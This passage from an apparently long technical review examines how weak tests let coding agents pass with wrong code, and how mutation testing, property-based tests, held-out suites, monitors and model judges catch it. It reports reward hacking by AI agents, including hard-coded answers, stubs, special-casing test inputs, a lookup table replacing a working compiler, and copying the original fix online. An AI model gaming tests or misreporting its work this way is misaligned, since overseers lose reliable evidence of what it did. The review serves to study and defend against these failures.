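| Correct | 4 |
| Uncertain, mostly because the request didn't say what should happen | 51 |

From these results, they estimate that about 11% of all accepted patches were wrong, which raised the agents' scores by about six percentage points.

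The large uncertain group is a reason for caution about the 19.8% from SWE-ABS. One SWE-ABS example is a Django task that involved passing a database password to another program. The reference solution converts the password to text first. The original tests used only text passwords, but a new test used a number, and 25 patches failed it because they didn't convert the number to text. A reviewer could reasonably call the missing conversion either a fault or a detail that the request left open.

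A clearer example comes from another Django task, in which a button should have appeared for users with permission to add records. One agent's patch showed it only to users who could both add and change records. The original tests included no user who could add records but not change them.

Some wrong patches resemble the deletions that Kali made. SymPy, a mathematics library, wrongly reported real coordinates as imaginary when a setting was off. One agent stopped the error by skipping the check whenever the setting was off, so the library also accepted coordinates that really were imaginary.

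None of this shows that the agents were cheating. Wang and colleagues point out that agents can't see this benchmark's tests, so they couldn't have fitted their code to them directly. The SWE-ABS researchers classified 100 of the rejected patches, 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes. Most of the rest involved wrong data types or mishandled edge cases. They suspect that training on test results encourages shallow solutions, but they did not test this. Judged by outcome, these patches would count as reward hacking if the tests set a reward, but most of them look like ordinary mistakes.

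### How lax is a generated test?

Mutants can also measure a single test. Developers often ask a language model to turn a bug report into a test, and the usual check is that the test fails on the faulty code and passes on the reference fix. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) shows how little this check can guarantee. For each task, a model wrote 280 attempted fixes, most of them meant to look plausible but be wrong. There were 56 of each kind:

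- a free attempt with no special instruction
- a fix that hides the symptom, for instance by suppressing a warning
- a fix for only some of the affected cases
- a special case for the exact input that the test uses
- a similar but incorrect operation, such as `>=` where the code needs `>`

The third and fourth kinds are partial implementations and special-casing, two of the shortcuts that a policy might learn. The researchers ran every attempted fix against both the generated test and the developers' own test. They define

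laxity rate = fixes that pass the generated test but fail the developers' test / all fixes.

If 70 of the 280 fixes slipped past the generated test in this way, its laxity rate would be 25%. The researchers called a test rigorous if its rate was below the median, about 20%, and lax otherwise. They called a test misaligned if it rejected the reference fix. Then they gave the tests to a coding agent running on GPT-5-mini and compared its results with and without them:

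| Generated test | Bugs fixed without the test | Bugs fixed with the test |
|---|---|---|
| Rigorous | 67.3% | 75.8% |
| Lax | 69.5% | 69.5% |
| Misaligned | 44.5% | 40.9% |

The lax tests passed the usual check but did not help the agent overall. The rigorous tests did better at all the other cutoffs the researchers tried, although the lax tests also showed a small benefit at some of them.

The laxity rate uses the developers' test as the standard, so it leaves out wrong fixes that pass both that test and the generated one. The SWE-ABS results suggest that such fixes may be common.

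The problem gets worse when one agent writes both the test and the fix. In the same paper, the agent got both wrong on 19.9% of tasks, compared with the 10.6% expected if the two kinds of error were unrelated. An agent that misunderstands the bug report is likely to make the same mistake in both the test and the fix, so the wrong fix passes the test.

The paper's tool, CoHarden, tries to reduce this by having the agent write a test before it changes any code. After the agent writes a fix, a model generates up to 12 mutants of it. The tool checks whether the agent's latest test accepts mutants that the previous version rejected, and makes the agent keep working if it accepts too many. With GPT-5-mini, this raised the share of bugs fixed from 61.4% to 69.4%. The gain needed both parts of the method, since the figure was 62.4% without the early test and 61.0% without the mutants.

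CoHarden needs no reference fix, so it can be used on a new bug. But it creates its mutants from the agent's own fix, so if the fix and the test are based on the same misunderstanding, mutating the fix may not reveal it.

### Cost and use in training

Traditional mutation testing takes a lot of computing time because the tests have to run again for every mutant. Budd and colleagues' Fortran tool could make 23 kinds of change to a program. The number of mutants was roughly proportional to the number of places where the program used a variable or constant, multiplied by the number of different variables and constants. A program with 200 such places and 30 different variables and constants could have about 6,000 mutants.

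Having a model write a few relevant mutants keeps the number of test runs small, but running the model costs money. SWE-ABS cost about $2.50 and took 18.5 minutes per task, compared with $1.60 and 12.3 minutes for UTBoost. CoHarden cost $0.84 per task in total, and less than a tenth of that went to making the mutants.

These costs are modest for a training set, since a developer strengthens each suite only once, while a policy may attempt the task hundreds of times. Liu and colleagues have already screened 17,861 training tasks with model-written wrong patches, and strengthening that many suites at SWE-ABS's price would cost about $45,000. The human work could be a bigger obstacle. If about one task in ten again ended up with overly strict tests, people would have to find and fix about 1,900 suites, or the policy would lose reward for correct solutions.

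Developers could also use mutants to reward a model for writing tests, but the mutation score alone would be easy to exploit. The test `assert False` fails on every program, so it kills every mutant. Developers would have to reward only tests that the reference passes, and preferably that several other correct solutions pass too, since a test that accepts only the reference's exact behaviour would also kill many mutants. If the reward counted equivalent mutants as faults, the model would get a higher reward for writing tests that reject correct code.

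## How does property-based testing expose code that handles only the tested inputs?

Code that handles only the tested inputs can pass because those inputs never change. Property-based testing replaces them with random inputs, typically a hundred or more each time a test runs. The programmer writes a property, a statement that must hold for every valid input, and a tool checks it on each random input, so nobody has to work out the right output for each one.

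### From a property to a small failure

Claessen and Hughes (2000), in *QuickCheck*, introduced the method as a tool for the programming language Haskell. Hypothesis is a widely used library that does the same for Python. A test has four steps:

1. The programmer writes the property.
2. A generator produces random inputs of the right kind, such as lists of whole numbers.
3. The tool runs the program on each input and checks the property. QuickCheck and Hypothesis both try 100 inputs by default.
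4. If the property fails, the tool looks for a smaller input that also fails, and reports that one. This is called shrinking.

The first version of QuickCheck reported whatever failing input it found, however large. Andy Gill, an early user, made it try smaller versions of the input, such as one branch of a tree. Hypothesis records the choices its generator made while building the input and tries to remove or simplify them, keeping a change only if the new input still triggers the same bug.

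Claessen and Hughes begin with a function that reverses a list. Written in Python, it should satisfy three properties:

```python
reverse([x]) == [x]
reverse(xs + ys) == reverse(ys) + reverse(xs)
reverse(reverse(xs)) == xs
```

Claessen and Hughes give three properties for a function that reverses lists: reversing a one-element list leaves it unchanged, reversing two joined lists gives the reverse of the second followed by the reverse of the first, and reversing a list twice returns the original. A stub that returns its input unchanged always satisfies the first and third, so testing those two with a million random inputs wouldn't expose it. Only the second property rules it out. Claessen and Hughes point out that only the correct function satisfies both of the first two.

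### Three properties for `dedupe`

The function `dedupe` must remove repeats and keep the order in which items first appeared. An obvious property is that its output contains no repeats:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(st.lists(st.integers()))
def test_no_repeats(xs):
    out = dedupe(xs)
    assert len(out) == len(set(out))
```

The `@given` line makes Hypothesis call the test with many random lists of whole numbers. This test catches the identity stub, which fails on `[0, 0]`. It also catches the program that removes only adjacent repeats, which passed the improved tests in the previous section. The smallest list on which that program fails is `[0, 1, 0]`.

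But the cruder stub `return []` passes, because an empty list has no repeats. To rule it out, the test also needs to check that the output has the same set of items as the input:

```python
    assert set(out) == set(xs)
```

Now `return []` fails on `[0]`. The next program still passes both checks:

```python
def dedupe(xs):
    return sorted(set(xs))
```

It removes all repeats and loses no items, but it puts them in numerical order. It also passes the three original example tests, whose inputs happened to be in numerical order already. Only a check on the order of first appearance catches it:

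```python
    positions = [xs.index(x) for x in out]
    assert positions == sorted(positions)
```

Here `xs.index(x)` finds where each item first appears in the input. For `[1, 0]`, the sorting program returns `[0, 1]`, so the positions are `[1, 0]` and the check fails.

| Program | No repeats | Same set of items | Order of first appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return xs` | fails on `[0, 0]` | passes | fails on `[0, 1, 0]` |
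| Removes only adjacent repeats | fails on `[0, 1, 0]` | passes | fails on `[0, 1, 0]` |
| `return []` | passes | fails on `[0]` | passes |
| `return sorted(set(xs))` | passes | passes | fails on `[1, 0]` |
| Reference | passes | passes | passes |

Together, the three properties allow only one output for each input. If any one is missing, some wrong program can pass on every list. A policy can therefore exploit weak properties as well as weak examples.

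Weak properties are easy to write by accident. The opening example in the Hypothesis documentation tests a sorting function by checking that the output is in order and has the same set of items as the input. On lists of whole numbers, `sorted(set(xs))` would pass that test even though it wrongly drops repeated items. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same fault to illustrate the method, but its test catches the fault because it also checks that each item appears the right number of times.

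### Kinds of property

Most properties belong to one of four kinds, and three of them have a typical stub that can pass:

| Kind | Example | Wrong code that passes on every input |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | the output of `dedupe` has no repeats | `return []` |
| Round trip | `decompress(compress(x)) == x` | both functions return their input |
| Comparison with a reference | `dedupe(xs) == slow_dedupe(xs)` | none, if the reference is right |
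| Relation between outputs | `dedupe(xs + xs) == dedupe(xs)` | `return []` or `return sorted(set(xs))` |

Comparing the code's output with a reference implementation's is the strictest kind of property, since it fixes the whole output. The reference can be slow, as long as it is simple enough to trust. Claessen and Hughes compared two programs that look for contradictions in logical formulas, one much simpler than the other, and found three bugs. Builders of training tasks usually have a reference solution already, so they could use it to check the code's outputs on random inputs. But this works only if the task has one right answer, or if the comparison accepts other right answers.

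The last kind, a metamorphic relation, helps when nobody knows the right output. *Gimitest* (2026) gives a formal definition for a program P and inputs x and y:

r_in(x, y) ⟹ r_out(P(x), P(y)).

Some properties specify how outputs must be related when their inputs are related in a given way. For example, sin(π − x) must equal sin(x) for every x. *Gimitest* notes that satisfying such a relation is necessary for correctness but not sufficient. A function that always returns the same constant is an extreme case, because it satisfies any relation that only requires two outputs to be equal.

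### How many random inputs are enough?

Let p be the share of generated inputs that reveal a fault. One random input misses the fault with probability 1 − p, so n independent inputs all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of detecting it is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of inputs that reveal the fault | 100 inputs | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.4% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
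| 0.01 | 63.4% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 9.5% | 63.2% | over 99.9% |
| 0.00001 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

For a 95% chance, a test needs about 3/p inputs, which is 3,000 if p is 0.001.

A program that only recognises the visible test inputs is wrong for almost all others, so the first few random inputs will expose it. Partial implementations can be much harder to catch. Suppose a test compares `days_in_month` with Python's own calendar, using a random month and a random year from 1 to 9999. A version that ignores leap years is wrong for about 2% of these inputs, so 100 inputs have an 87% chance of exposing it. A version that treats every fourth year as a leap year is wrong only in February of years such as 1900, which is about 0.06% of the inputs, so 100 inputs have a 6% chance of exposing it.

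Improving the generator would help more than running more inputs. If half of the inputs were February in a year divisible by 100, more than a third of all inputs would expose the second fault, and a run of 100 inputs would almost certainly catch it.

The generator also affects whether a test catches the identity stub for `dedupe`. If a list has five items, each drawn at random from a million numbers, only about one list in 100,000 contains a repeat, so the stub would pass 100 inputs 99.9% of the time. With only ten possible numbers, 70% of the lists contain a repeat. If the generator never produces a revealing input, more runs don't help, as with the GPU test that gave ReLU only positive numbers.

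The formula assumes independent inputs. Real tools also use tactics such as starting with small inputs and gradually making them larger, so the figures are only a guide.

Claessen and Hughes found that a test can run on many inputs and still check very little. They tested a function that inserts a number into an ordered list. QuickCheck generated random lists and threw away those that weren't in order. Short lists are much more likely to be in order by chance, so in one run 81 of the 100 remaining lists had at most one item. It would be easy to write a faulty insertion function that works for such lists. They solved the problem with a generator that builds ordered lists directly. QuickCheck can report what kinds of input it used, but only if the programmer asks for this.

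### Can language models write good properties?

Property-based testing has not spread widely because writing properties and generators takes time and skill. Language models could do much of this work, and they have improved at it quickly. *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (Vikram, Lemieux and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4 wrote correct tests for only 21% of the properties extractable from software documentation.

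Two years later, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues used an agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 to look for bugs in 100 Python packages (*Agentic Property-Based Testing*, 2025). The agent read the code and documentation, wrote properties, ran the tests, and reconsidered each failure before reporting it. It produced 984 bug reports. A model scored the reports, and the researchers checked a random sample of 50 from the top-scoring 80%. They judged 56% of the sample to be real bugs.

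One of the bugs was in a function that splits a dictionary into chunks, part of a toolkit for Amazon's cloud services. The agent's property was that putting the chunks back together should restore the original dictionary, but the function returned the first chunk repeatedly. A test with a dictionary small enough to fit in one chunk could have passed despite the bug.

Some of the false alarms came from reasonable guesses about what the code was for. For example, the agent tested whether the `LookupDict` class behaved like an ordinary Python dictionary, but its developers never meant it to.

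PBT-Bench measures how many bugs agents miss. Jing and colleagues planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries, choosing ones that the libraries' own tests didn't catch and ordinary random inputs would rarely trigger. The agents had to find them using the documentation. One prompt asked only for a failing test, while the other told agents to write property-based tests with Hypothesis and cover the whole documentation.

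| Model | Bugs found with the open-ended prompt | Bugs found with the property prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.3% | 81.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 53.5% | 78.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.2% | 61.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50.1% | 42.1% |

The second prompt also asked for more thorough work, so these results don't show that properties are better than examples. The request for thoroughness probably explains much of Opus 4.8's gain, because with the open-ended prompt it usually stopped after finding one bug.

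The researchers also studied a sample of the failures under the property prompt. In 31% of them, the generator's range was too narrow to include the inputs that triggered the bug. In another 31%, the agent had filtered those inputs out. The same mistake in the test for `dedupe` would look like this:

```python
from hypothesis import assume

@given(st.lists(st.integers()))
def test_no_repeats(xs):
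    assume(len(xs) == len(set(xs)))
    out = dedupe(xs)
    assert len(out) == len(set(out))
```

The `assume` line discards every list that contains a repeat, so the identity stub passes. Agents usually add such filters to avoid false alarms from invalid inputs, but a policy rewarded for passing its own property tests could use them to remove every difficult case.

*A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) applied the method of Maaz and colleagues to larger systems, including databases and compilers. The agent, running on Claude Opus 5, wrote 2,352 tests for ten programs, and the tests produced 627 distinct failures. The researchers examined 30 of these failures and found that nine were real bugs. Because the sample was so small, the true share of failures that were real bugs could be anywhere from 17% to 48%.

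Reviewing the failures made a large difference. In a separate search for bugs, a model first discarded the failures it classified as false alarms. The researchers then read and reproduced each remaining bug before reporting it. Of the 180 bugs they reported, developers had confirmed 109, rejected three and not yet answered the rest. Other people had already reported 44 of the confirmed bugs, so 65 were new. Only 24 of the 180 were crashes or similar failures. The others were wrong results, which a test can't detect without a property or some other oracle.

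*Ephyra* (2026) describes another project in which coding agents write properties and generators under human guidance. The project found 167 confirmed bugs in six systems, including 63 in the database SQLite.

### Checking code that a model wrote

Those studies looked for bugs in existing software. He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PGS*, used properties to check and repair new code. Their system, PGS, uses one model to write a program and another to test it:

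1. The tester proposes five properties from the problem description and turns them into checks.
2. It discards any property that contradicts the examples in the problem.
3. It creates 64 inputs and runs the program on them.
4. If a property fails, it picks the shortest failing input and sends it to the first model, with the broken property.
5. The first model repairs the program. The cycle repeats up to five times.

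This can work only if a model can write a good property for a problem it can't solve. On 100 programming-contest problems, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved 63, but it wrote a property that separated right solutions from wrong ones for 87. Discarding properties that contradicted the examples raised the 87 to 93. On the hardest third of the problems, the model solved 32% and wrote a good property for 88% after the same filtering.

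On the full set of 880 problems, 25.3% of the model's first programs ran normally but gave a wrong answer. After the researchers added the property checks, 12.6% still gave a wrong answer without breaking a property. The share of programs that passed stayed at 64.4%, which suggests the checks rarely rejected correct programs.

The properties exposed about half of these wrong programs. If a reward had depended only on these checks, about one in six rewarded programs would have been wrong (12.6 out of 77.0).

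The repairs raised the share of problems solved from 64.4% to 76.5%. The researchers also added the parts of the system one at a time. Using the shortest failing input added 2.8 percentage points, and using properties added only 1.3. Discarding bad properties added another 3.1, and repeating the cycle added the remaining 4.9.

### Properties as a reward

During training, a grader that generates new random inputs for every attempt rewards partial implementations much less reliably than fixed tests do. With 100 inputs per attempt, a program that fails on 1% of inputs (p = 0.01) passes only 37% of the time. In experiments in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, a model stopped exploiting a reward error that occurred half of the time. But a program with p = 0.001 would still pass about 90% of the time, so its reward would be almost as reliable as with an ordinary test suite.

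False alarms are a bigger problem in training than in a search for bugs, because they deny reward to correct programs. Claessen and Hughes found that the errors their tests revealed were divided about evenly among the program, the property and the generator. Developers can discard any property that the reference solution fails, much as PGS uses the examples. This doesn't remove properties that the reference satisfies but other correct solutions don't, such as a requirement for sorted output when the task allows any order.

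*Option-GRPO* (Kadam, 2026) describes training a 32-billion-parameter model to use software libraries it hasn't seen before, with a reward that includes property tests. The system generates the properties without anyone writing tests, using each library's type signatures, which state what kind of value each function takes and returns. The trained model solved 61.4% of the tasks at the first attempt, compared with 52.7% for a simpler form of reinforcement learning. This compares two ways of organising the training, so it doesn't show how much the properties helped.

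Properties based only on types are likely to be weak. The signature of `is_valid_card` only requires it to return true or false, so `return True` satisfies it for every card number.

Formal verification avoids the problem of rare inputs because it proves that a property holds for every input. However, code can still pass verification without implementing the intended algorithm. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a policy trained to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. In some tasks, the specification accidentally included a helper function that computed the answer, so the policy could earn the full reward by calling that function.

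Letting the model write the specification creates a different loophole. *SpecRL* (2026) trains a model to write specifications for existing programs. The model could write `ensures true`, which is easy to prove because it places no requirement on the program's result. Such a specification could score higher than a serious attempt that failed verification, so *SpecRL* gives it a reward of zero.

### Where properties are hard to state

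Properties suit functions with clear rules, such as sorting, compression and calendar calculations. For other tasks, stating the rule can be as hard as writing the program. Claessen and Hughes wrote that specifying one of their algorithms correctly may have taken more work than writing the algorithm.

A shop's discount rules may be just a list of special cases. A complete property would have to repeat that list, and anyone who misread the rules could make the same mistake in both the code and the property. Jing and colleagues excluded several other kinds of bug from their benchmark because property-based tests handle them poorly. These include display faults and faults that depend on database state or the order in which network messages arrive.

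Sometimes a rule is clear but the program doesn't show whether the rule was followed. Naziri and colleagues tested cronie, which runs jobs at scheduled times. Its manual explains which lines in a file are settings and which are jobs, but its output doesn't show how it read a particular line. Cronie allows at most 1,000 settings, so the agent wrote 1,000 settings followed by the line to be tested. An error meant that cronie had read the line as another setting.

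Metamorphic relations can help when the right output is unknown, but someone has to be sure they are true. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) describes mathematical optimisation as a rare field with many provable relations. In other fields, people or models often guess them. In *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026), a model proposed a relation for a program that reads YAML, a common format for configuration files. The relation looked right but didn't hold for one way of writing text in YAML, so the test raised a false alarm.

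Generators for complex inputs can also miss faults. A random string of characters is almost never a valid C program, so a compiler test needs a generator that follows the rules of the language. But if the generator produces only valid programs, the test can't reveal that a compiler accepts invalid ones, which was the main fault in the compiler that Claude wrote. Finding that fault requires a second generator that deliberately breaks the rules. In a sample of the tests that Naziri and colleagues studied, only about 6% mainly checked that a program rejects invalid input.

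## Do stronger tests stop the behaviour?

When the reward is binary, a stub that fails a test receives none, so training does not reinforce it. This argument holds for any particular stub, as the stricter test of `dedupe` showed.

But when stronger tests stop rewarding a wrong program, the policy won't necessarily learn to write a correct one. It might switch to another wrong program that the new tests still accept, or it might just fail more often, as the repair tool GenProg did when better tests left it with no patches.

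### More visible tests, the same held-out tests

Zhao and colleagues tried richer tests on SpecBench, their benchmark of large programming tasks. They kept the held-out tests fixed and gave agents one of three visible suites:

- tests of single features, as in their other experiments
- the same tests plus some that combine features
- a fuller suite, with combinations about as difficult as the held-out ones

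Thin tests were not the whole problem. Once the visible tests included combinations, the gap between the visible and held-out pass rates fell from 35 points to 9 for the SQL database, but it grew by 25 points for the C compiler and barely moved on several other tasks.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that better tests alone can't eliminate reward hacking. They think richer tests help when an agent can do the work but has no signal that the work is needed, but can make reward hacking worse when the combinations are hard to get right. They think the compiler agents struggled because the larger suite imposed conflicting requirements on closely connected code.

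Another reading, in line with Kezendirane's objection, is that much of the gap was ordinary failure. On this view, the database agents learned from the new tests what work was missing and did it, while the compiler agents also learned what was missing but couldn't do it.

The gap is also an awkward measure of progress, because it can grow even when a compiler improves on both sets of tests. If a compiler goes from passing 50% of the visible tests and 40% of the held-out ones to passing 90% and 60%, its gap grows from 10 points to 30. Zhao and colleagues report only the gaps for this experiment, so we can't tell whether the compilers got better or worse.

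The numbers are noisy too. For the database, a fall of 26 points is about three held-out tests. Compiler gaps under one search method ranged from 0 to 99 points, with a median of 55. In one of those runs, the agent had already written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program replaced it with a lookup table of stored answers that passed 97% of the visible tests and 0% of the held-out ones. A few such choices could change the average a lot.

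The experiment is good evidence that tests of combined features are worth adding and that they don't always work. But it involved no training, so it can't show what a model learns when its reward depends on stronger tests.

### Training on stronger tests

Few training runs have compared weak and strong tests on the same tasks. Liu and colleagues found the clearest gain so far, on repository tasks. They had strengthened 4,909 of the 5,351 test suites that accepted a wrong patch. Each new check had to accept the reference solution and follow from the request or from established behaviour, not from details of the reference.

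*Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller gain on programming-contest problems. Its method resembles mutation testing. A language model first writes faulty programs that pass some but not all of the original tests, then writes inputs meant to make those programs fail. The researchers group the tests by which faulty programs they catch and choose some from each group, so that the suite doesn't repeatedly check for the same mistake.

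Qwen3-32B solved 65.4% of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, after training with the original tests, and 67.8% after training with the new ones. Both suites had about 40 tests per problem, so the gain came from choosing better tests, not from adding more.

Both studies measured how many new problems the model solved, so neither shows whether it wrote fewer wrong programs that pass the tests. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looked at this more directly. Starting from 512 repository tasks, it found that at least 26% of the distinct passing patches were wrong. A patch counted as wrong only if it broke something that worked before and a script demonstrated the fault.

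They turned these scripts into 493 new tests, which covered 143 of the tasks and caught about a quarter of the wrong patches in a sample from training. They then trained a nine-billion-parameter model with the new tests and compared it with the same model trained without them.

The reward on those 143 tasks fell by about 13 points. Stricter tests reject more of the same patches, so the drop alone doesn't show that the policy changed. The researchers used the new tests to regrade patches from the policy trained on the old ones, and its reward fell by almost as much. In the two runs they could compare, the policy trained on the new tests passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often than the policy trained on the old tests. Training on the new tests removed the reward for some wrong patches, but the policy still wrote much the same code.

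This is the best direct evidence that stronger tests can fail to change behaviour, but it has limits. Training was short, and each task came up two or three times. About three quarters of the wrong patches still earned the full reward. Patches that break something nearby are probably mostly honest mistakes that differ slightly from each other, so they give training a less consistent target than a repeated `return True` would.

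Monitoring how the agent worked led to a bigger change. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) added a monitor that compares each attempt's commands, network use and edits with a list of suspicious patterns, such as opening the original fix online. Attempts that match a pattern lose reward. A reviewing agent periodically looks for new tricks and adds them to the list.

| Average over three benchmarks | Without monitor | With monitor |
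|---|---|---|
| Passed, nothing suspicious | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed, with suspicious behaviour | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A developer who looked only at the last row would think the monitor had made the model worse. But the same monitor supplied both the penalty and the measurement, so the policy may also have learned tricks that weren't on the list. Most of the patterns on the list concern finding the answer or interfering with the tests, so an agent that simply wrote a stub could pass unnoticed.

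None of these training runs included a comparison of hidden and visible tests or a separate count of stubs. The nearest evidence on access to the tests comes from existing models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports that protecting the grader, limiting file access and similar measures cut the rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8%, while agents still completed about 83% of their tasks.

### How the other defences compare

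Stronger tests are one defence among several, and each has its own blind spots:

| Defence | What it catches best | What it tends to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | hard-coded answers, hollow and partial implementations | faults on inputs that neither suite includes | writing a second suite that differs from the first |
| Rules that reject suspect code or actions | known tricks with a recognisable form | new tricks, and code that is simply absent | rejecting some legitimate work |
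| Model judges that read the code | hard-coded answers, unused code, obvious stubs | omissions in large programs | running the judge, and the risk that a policy learns to please it |
| Human review | missing functions, poor design, unusable code | subtle faults, and anything outside the sample | people's time |

Held-out tests can reveal that a policy writes hollow code, but they don't stop it from doing so because they don't affect the reward. A developer who starts rewarding the policy for passing them needs a new held-out suite. Developers can apply rules to every attempt, as they did with bans on certain words in GPU kernel training, but rules only work against tricks that somebody has already seen.

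*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared held-out tests with model judges. The researchers gave three coding agents 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench. Each agent worked in a folder containing the problem, most of its tests and the script that ran them, and could edit any of these files. The researchers secretly held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to a maximum of ten. The judges saw the problem and the finished program, but not the tests. A person then reviewed the submissions that any method had flagged.

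The judges did well when the problem was clear. On these problems, GPT-5 caught every known case of reward hacking by Codex and Claude Code, with one false alarm. Held-out tests added little. Across the three agents, 14 programs passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Ten contained hard-coded answers or shortcuts that couldn't work in general, but the other four were genuine attempts that ran too slowly or missed an edge case. Three of Claude Code's shortcuts passed both sets of tests.

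The judges' record is based on very few cases. On the clear problems, only four of the submissions by Codex and Claude Code met the researchers' definition of reward hacking, and all four contained hard-coded answers.

There is also good reason to expect a different result for partial implementations, because the researchers drew their held-out tests at random from the same pool as the visible ones, so both sets had the same gaps. One of Claude Code's programs tried every possibility for small inputs and printed 0 for all larger ones. If 0 is the right answer for nearly all the large inputs in the pool, a random sample won't expose such a program. SpecBench's held-out tests are better suited to catching partial implementations because they test different kinds of things from the visible ones.

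The programs in EVILGENIE were also short enough for a judge to read in full. Gabor and colleagues point out that other researchers had less success with judges, and that large codebases are probably harder to judge.

Whether a judge or a test is better at catching a cheat also depends on its form. A judge can spot hard-coding because it adds something odd to the program, such as a table of answers. A partial implementation is harder to spot because it leaves something out. To find the fault in `days_in_month`, a judge has to think of leap years unprompted, whereas a test for February 2024 finds it by running the code. A compiler of 100,000 lines can accept invalid programs without any single line looking wrong. Either method should catch a plain `return True`.

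Judges become less reliable when their scores determine the reward. The Qwen Team trained models to build web pages and had judges score the code and screenshots. The models learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code. A judge that clicked through the page in a browser avoided this problem, and models trained with it did better on test tasks.

Running the code can also reveal a model judge's mistakes. Rajan asked a model whether newly written tests would block particular wrong patches. Of the model's "yes" answers, 61 could be checked by running the tests, and 30 of those were wrong.

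People notice things that no test measures, as METR's reviewers did, but they can't score every attempt in a training run. Even the short runs by Zhang, Xu and colleagues produced 10,240 attempts each. At ten minutes per attempt, reviewing one run would take about 1,700 hours.

Having people review each task's tests once is more practical. According to Rajan, SWE-bench Pro's maintainers spent 404 hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then had Claude Sonnet 5.5 attack 100 tasks from the repaired version, and wrong patches passed the tests on 23 of them. One of those patches added a security option that rejected only the two arguments used in the tests.

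### Asking the agent to review its own progress

An approach that takes less work is to have the agent review its own work for signs that it is exploiting the tests. Zhao and colleagues tried this before SpecBench, in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*. Three models each spent 100 steps improving programs for a visible score. At certain points, the model received the history of its changes and scores and judged whether it was exploiting the benchmark. If it flagged exploitation, its later prompts included the warning. The tests and scoring stayed the same.

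The researchers used 43 GPU tasks from KernelBench and ten optimisation problems from ALE-Bench. They counted a result as reward hacking if the visible score improved but a more realistic score didn't. For a GPU kernel, the visible score was the kernel's own speed, and the realistic score was the speed of training a whole model with it.

| When the agent reviewed its progress | Reward hacking on KernelBench | Reward hacking on ALE-Bench |
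|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After a random 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After a random 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After a random 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing after each new best score worked best on KernelBench and worst on ALE-Bench. Reviewing after 15% of steps helped but reviewing after 10% or 20% didn't, which is hard to explain, so some of the improvement may be chance. The definition of reward hacking is also broad enough to include a correct kernel that runs faster by itself but doesn't speed up the whole model, and reflecting on motives wouldn't change that. These results give little reason to rely on self-review while the agent's goal remains the visible score.

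### What stricter tests cost

The most serious drawback of stricter tests is that they may reject correct work. Zhang, Xu and colleagues examined 2,001 tasks from SWE-Gym, a public training set, and judged that 55% had a test that rejects some correct fixes. To confirm each case, they had a model write a reasonable alternative fix and ran the tests on it.

One task asked for a warning that pandas, a data library, would soon stop accepting a certain kind of input. The request didn't specify the wording, but the test required the original developers' exact sentence. All eight attempts in one group added a warning. Two happened to use that sentence and earned the reward, while four others failed only because their wording differed. Training then favoured solutions with that sentence over equally good ones.

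Removing or repairing tasks with overly strict tests helped more than adding tests to catch more wrong patches. Models trained on the cleaned set scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two benchmarks than models trained on the original tasks, while the added tests made no detectable difference. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the added tests caught only a quarter of the wrong patches, but it suggests that a developer should check whether existing tests are too strict before adding more.

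Tests that reject correct answers may also encourage cheating. One problem in EVILGENIE asked for any pair of numbers that met certain conditions, yet the grader accepted only one pair. Codex hard-coded answers in one of 145 clear problems and in four of nine problems with faults like this. Nine problems are too few to estimate a precise rate, but the agent had almost no honest way to pass some of them.

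**Errors in generated tests.** Language models can write tests easily, but many of the tests are wrong. Rajan had a model write tests to block known wrong patches. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 failed on the reference solution. A developer can automatically discard such tests by running them against the reference solution, but this doesn't catch tests that accept the reference and reject other correct solutions. That fault was also common in the tests that SWE-ABS generated.

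Zhang, Yan and colleagues discarded about 30% of their generated tests as invalid, then found by hand that about 10% of the rest were also invalid. If each of 40 tests independently had a 10% chance of rejecting a correct program, that program would pass all of them only 1.5% of the time. The model still improved, so the bad tests were probably concentrated in certain problems or harmless to most programs.

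Every extra test adds running time to every attempt, and *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) describes running the tests as an important bottleneck in training agents. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) added tests with large inputs to contest problems to measure speed. The slowest 5% of the original tests took at least 0.15 seconds, compared with at least 1.3 seconds for the slowest 5% of the new ones. They made the new tests slow on purpose, so ordinary extra tests should take less time. Their quality checks also removed most of the problems, leaving 2,723 of 12,275.

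When a task is hard, stronger tests can leave a model with no rewarded attempts to learn from. Partial credit is one remedy. Zhang, Yan and colleagues gave a reward of 1.1 for passing every test, −0.1 for passing none, and a tenth of the pass rate otherwise. This raised their model's score from 67.8% to 68.4%.

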